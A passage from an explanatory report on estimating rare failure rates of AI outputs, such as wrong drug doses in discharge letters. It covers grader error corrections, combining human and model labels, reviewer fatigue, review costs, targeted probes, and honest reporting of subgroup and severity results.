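Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

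In the example, the detector flags 1.0089 percent of the letters. The estimate is (0.010089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.0001, which is correct.

This works only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If the rate is 0.99 percent instead of 1 percent, the detector flags 0.9989 percent of the letters, and the formula gives an estimate of minus 12 failures in a million. If the rate is 1.01 percent, the estimate is 212 failures, more than twice the true number. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If the detector actually catches 80 percent of failures, the estimate falls only from 100 to 89.

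To measure the false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 990,000 good letters, almost as many as the model wrote. Even perfectly known error rates would not be enough, because the number of false alarms also varies by chance. The estimate would still have a standard error of about 112 failures.

Real calibration sets can be tiny by comparison. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured one classifier's specificity on 94 examples. The classifier got 91 right, so its false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9 percent. That range may be precise enough for a common property, but not for one that occurs once in 10,000 outputs.

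The social media company Pinterest uses a model to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), the company normally reports the uncorrected figure. It corrects the figure when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's bias could look like a real trend. Pinterest therefore concentrates on writing prompts that keep false alarms low. In the discharge-letter example, the false-alarm rate is 99 percent of the measured prevalence.

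The correction also fails if the detector flags nothing, because the formula then gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true prevalence. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes food orders. In one test, its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations, but human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 defects.

This gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, so better bug detection by the model grader would not have fixed it. In a later set of 220 conversations, the grader noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate did not use those findings.

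### Combining graders with human labels

Several recent methods combine a small set of human labels with a much larger set of grader labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference (PPI). The simplest form of PPI takes the flagged share and subtracts the average amount by which the grader overcounted on the human-labeled sample. A refined form, PPI++, is

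estimate = h + λ(g − g′)

Here h is the share of outputs in a random sample that people marked as failures, g′ is the share of that sample that the grader flagged, and g is the share of the remaining outputs that it flagged. The weight λ determines how much the grader's labels count. Chen and colleagues prove that simple PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

But for a very rare failure, these methods gain almost nothing from the detector in the example. The table applies the paper's formulas to a million letters, of which people label a random 10,000.

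| Method | Standard error, in failures per million |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 1,124 |
| Simple PPI | 1,000 |
| Human labels alone | 100 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 99.6 |

The true number is 100, so even the best estimate is very imprecise. The best λ is about 0.009, so PPI++ gives the detector almost no weight. If 20 percent of the letters had the failure, the same detector would reduce the standard error by more than half.

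*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together. It limits the error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible, which introduces some bias but makes the estimates vary less. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent, and a version that treated outputs separately according to the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30 percent. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

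Sometimes a developer only needs to show that the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts that limit into a limit on the flagged share. For a limit of 1 failure in 10,000, the detector in the example would have to flag less than 1.0089 percent of the letters. It would flag 1 percent even if the model never failed, so the test would have to detect a difference of less than 0.01 percentage points.

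Measuring a grader's error rates once and reusing them for every model is risky, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The correction for grader error divides by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), so a small J magnifies any mismatch between the reused rates and a model's actual rates. On a set of biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Reusing one set of error rates to compare models on biology produced a confident result in favor of the wrong model. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them.

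### Reviewing the flags and a sample of the rest

In two-stage checking, people read every flagged output and a random sample of the others. If they make no mistakes, they find the 90 real failures among the 10,089 flagged letters, so the developer no longer needs to estimate the false-alarm rate.

Ten failures remain among the 989,911 letters that the detector passed. A random sample of 10,000 of these letters has about a 10 percent chance of containing any of them. If reviewers find none in the sample, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03 percent, or about 297 missed failures. After about 20,000 reviews, the developer would therefore know that the million letters contain at least 90 failures and probably no more than about 390, and would have 90 examples to study.

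The random sample can reveal a large gap in the detector. If the detector misses another kind of failure that affects 1 letter in 1,000, the sample will contain about ten examples. But the sample can't show whether the detector catches 90 percent of the wrong doses or only half. If it catches half, 50 wrong doses would remain unflagged, and the sample would have a 60 percent chance of containing none of them.

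Sampling by risk makes better use of the reviews. Pinterest bases each item's chance of selection on its views and on a risk score from another model, then corrects for those chances in the final estimate. Even items with low scores can be selected. Dobi and colleagues report that the share of rule-breaking items in the samples was 6 to 11 times higher than when selection depended on views alone.

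In a simulation, moderate weighting by risk narrowed the confidence interval by 46 percent. With very heavy weighting, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with moderate weighting, because a few items with a tiny chance of selection can dominate the estimate.

### Subtle faults

*Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that graders do better when the evidence for an error is on the surface. Omissions are harder to catch. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), graders missed omissions in clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy tested, including extra votes and rewritten prompts, made them usable for checking individual notes.

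Graders also object to omissions that don't matter. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) looked at medical answers that a grader called incomplete and a clinician accepted. In about 80 percent of these cases, the grader's concern was unrelated to anything the clinician mentioned.

Human reviewers also miss many faults, and they often disagree, as the studies of faces and brain scans showed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites another in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks.

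Two reviewers can catch defects that one would miss. For the food-ordering agent, two people independently read 80 conversations; one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They agreed on 90 percent of the conversations overall, but on only 8 of the 16 that at least one of them had marked as defective. Zhang and colleagues report that 7 of the 8 disagreements were real defects that one person had missed.

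### Rare faults and tired reviewers

People reading the flagged letters would see a real failure about once in 112 letters. Research on visual search suggests that they would miss many of these failures. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the trials contained a target, and 30 percent when 1 percent of trials did. If reviewers missed 30 percent of the 90 flagged failures, they would find 63.

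*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not consistently change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners were not significantly less affected than novices. Feedback after every decision made the effect larger, possibly because nearly all of it confirmed that there was nothing to find.

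Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the published average may be too high. Participants in these experiments also searched images, so the effect may differ for people reading text.

Lapses of attention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) drew the conclusion in their title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, from an experiment with 60 people. To limit errors from fatigue, *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) spread each expert's annotation work over 30 to 60 days.

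A developer can make failures less rare by adding known ones to the queue. Adding 500 to the 10,089 flagged letters would raise the share of real failures from 0.9 to 5.6 percent and show how many reviewers miss. Caruso and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which short blocks with many targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report rare targets afterward. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that much of the research has found the effect hard to reduce.

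### What the reviews cost

Human labels for short texts can be cheap. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labeling a TikTok comment for hate speech cost $0.083 with people and about $0.001 with GPT-5.2. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers received $0.41 per example for deciding whether "they" was singular or plural. Discarding some workers' answers raised the cost to $0.93 per usable example.

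Reviewing the 10,089 flagged letters at $0.93 each would cost about $9,400, or $105 for each real failure. Reviewing all one million letters would cost about $930,000. Medical letters would need more expensive reviewers, and *Metric Match* (2026) reports that oncologists can charge up to $500 an hour. At that rate, reviewing the flagged letters for five minutes each would cost about $420,000.

The most capable graders can cost nearly as much as crowdworkers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.2 Pro costs $0.36 per example, compared with £0.41 for labels from three people.

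Average accuracy is also a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of the work with one system and 29.6 percent with the other.

### When a probe is enough

Suppose the model gets doses wrong only when a patient's weight is in pounds. If 1 letter in 5,000 gives the weight in pounds and the model gets half of those letters wrong, the overall error rate is 1 in 10,000. A probe of 20 such letters would produce about ten wrong doses, while 20 random letters would almost certainly produce none.

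But a developer who hasn't thought of pounds won't write that probe. If the failure can happen in any letter, an ordinary probe has no advantage, and the developer would need a method like the amplified sampling that Reichherzer and colleagues used for insecure code.

Probes can also supply known failures for testing a detector. MagicSchool created 570 examples with obvious faults, and its revised graders caught all of them. But some graders were tested on only 12 examples, and a grader that catches all 12 could still have a true sensitivity of 73.5 percent. Results on obvious faults are also weak evidence of how well a grader detects subtle ones.

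| | Automatic check of each output | Human ratings | Targeted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must know in advance | What counts as a failure, and the detector's error rates | Roughly what counts as a failure; reviewers may notice unexpected ones | The suspected failure and what may trigger it |
| Does it locate the fault? | Yes, if it checks parts or claims separately | Yes, if reviewers mark the faulty part | It identifies the conditions; someone still has to inspect the output |
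| Can it estimate prevalence? | Yes for common failures, but not reliably when false alarms far outnumber failures | Yes, with a large enough random sample | Only with data on how often the conditions occur, for example from replayed conversations |
| Main error | False alarms | Missing rare or subtle faults | Missing failures nobody suspected |
| Cost | About $0.001 to $0.36 per short text | About $0.08 to $0.93 per short text; up to $500 an hour for specialists | Few runs, but time to design and revise the test |

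### Reporting the worst results

Developers can report failures separately at each level of severity, as with translation errors. MagicSchool counts each test case once, under its most serious flag. This avoids counting a case twice, but it can hide changes in how often the less serious flags appear. After the changes to the graders, the number of cases counted in the least serious category rose from 47 to 49, although the number with any flag at that level fell from 459 to 50. Many of the 459 had also had a more serious flag, usually a false one, so they had been counted in another category. Publishing both totals avoids this confusion.

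Another option is to average only the worst outputs. If the good letters score 90 out of 100 and the 100 failures score 0, the overall mean hardly changes, but the mean of the worst 0.1 percent is 81, and the mean of the worst 0.01 percent is 0. This method requires reliable scores for individual outputs. If the scores came from the detector in the example, false alarms would make up nearly all of the worst 1 percent.

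Results by subgroup can reveal a concentrated failure. If all 100 wrong doses are in Swahili letters, and Swahili letters make up 1 percent of the total, 1 in 100 of them has a wrong dose. Pinterest records details such as the viewer's country for each sampled item, so analysts can calculate results for many subgroups from one sample. But small subgroups get few checks. A random sample of 10,000 letters would include about 100 in Swahili, and finding no failures among them would only put an upper limit of 3 percent on the failure rate for Swahili letters.

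### Cherry-picking and chance findings

Reporting many numbers gives a developer more opportunities to publicize only the flattering ones. It also produces more false alarms. Five severity levels in 20 subgroups make 100 comparisons between an old model and a new one. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, about five comparisons would look significant even if nothing had changed.

Developers can reduce both problems by choosing the main measures before seeing the results and publishing all of them, as OpenAI did when it registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4. They can also divide the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, each would need a p-value below 0.0005, which limits the chance of any false alarm to 5 percent. The stricter threshold also makes a real increase in a rare failure harder to detect.

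Pooling is a less drastic remedy. Reynolds tested three graders with and without a description of the correct behavior. Removing the description lowered one grader's agreement with the human labels by 16.7 points, a much larger drop than for the other two. Pooling the results in a statistical model that assumed the three effects were related reduced the estimate to 9.7 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 25.7. An extreme result from a small sample usually overstates the true effect, so the adjustment is sensible. But pooling can also make a real problem in one subgroup look smaller, so a developer should keep the separate counts and collect more data where they look bad.

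Pinterest sends an alert only when a weekly figure changes by more than a preset amount, typically 5 to 6.5 percent of its usual level. Staff then have the model relabel the same items, and experts read the ones that most affected the estimate. Such checks can prevent serious misreadings of a score. At MagicSchool, the pass rate for factual accuracy once fell from 97 to 11 percent in a day because a vendor had upgraded the grader model.

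A developer can also cherry-pick with a single aggregate score, by choosing which benchmarks to include and how to weight them. Some findings don't depend on a significance test. If a pharmacist confirms that a letter contains a dangerous dose, the failure is real no matter how many other comparisons the developer made, although one case doesn't show that the new model is worse than the old one.
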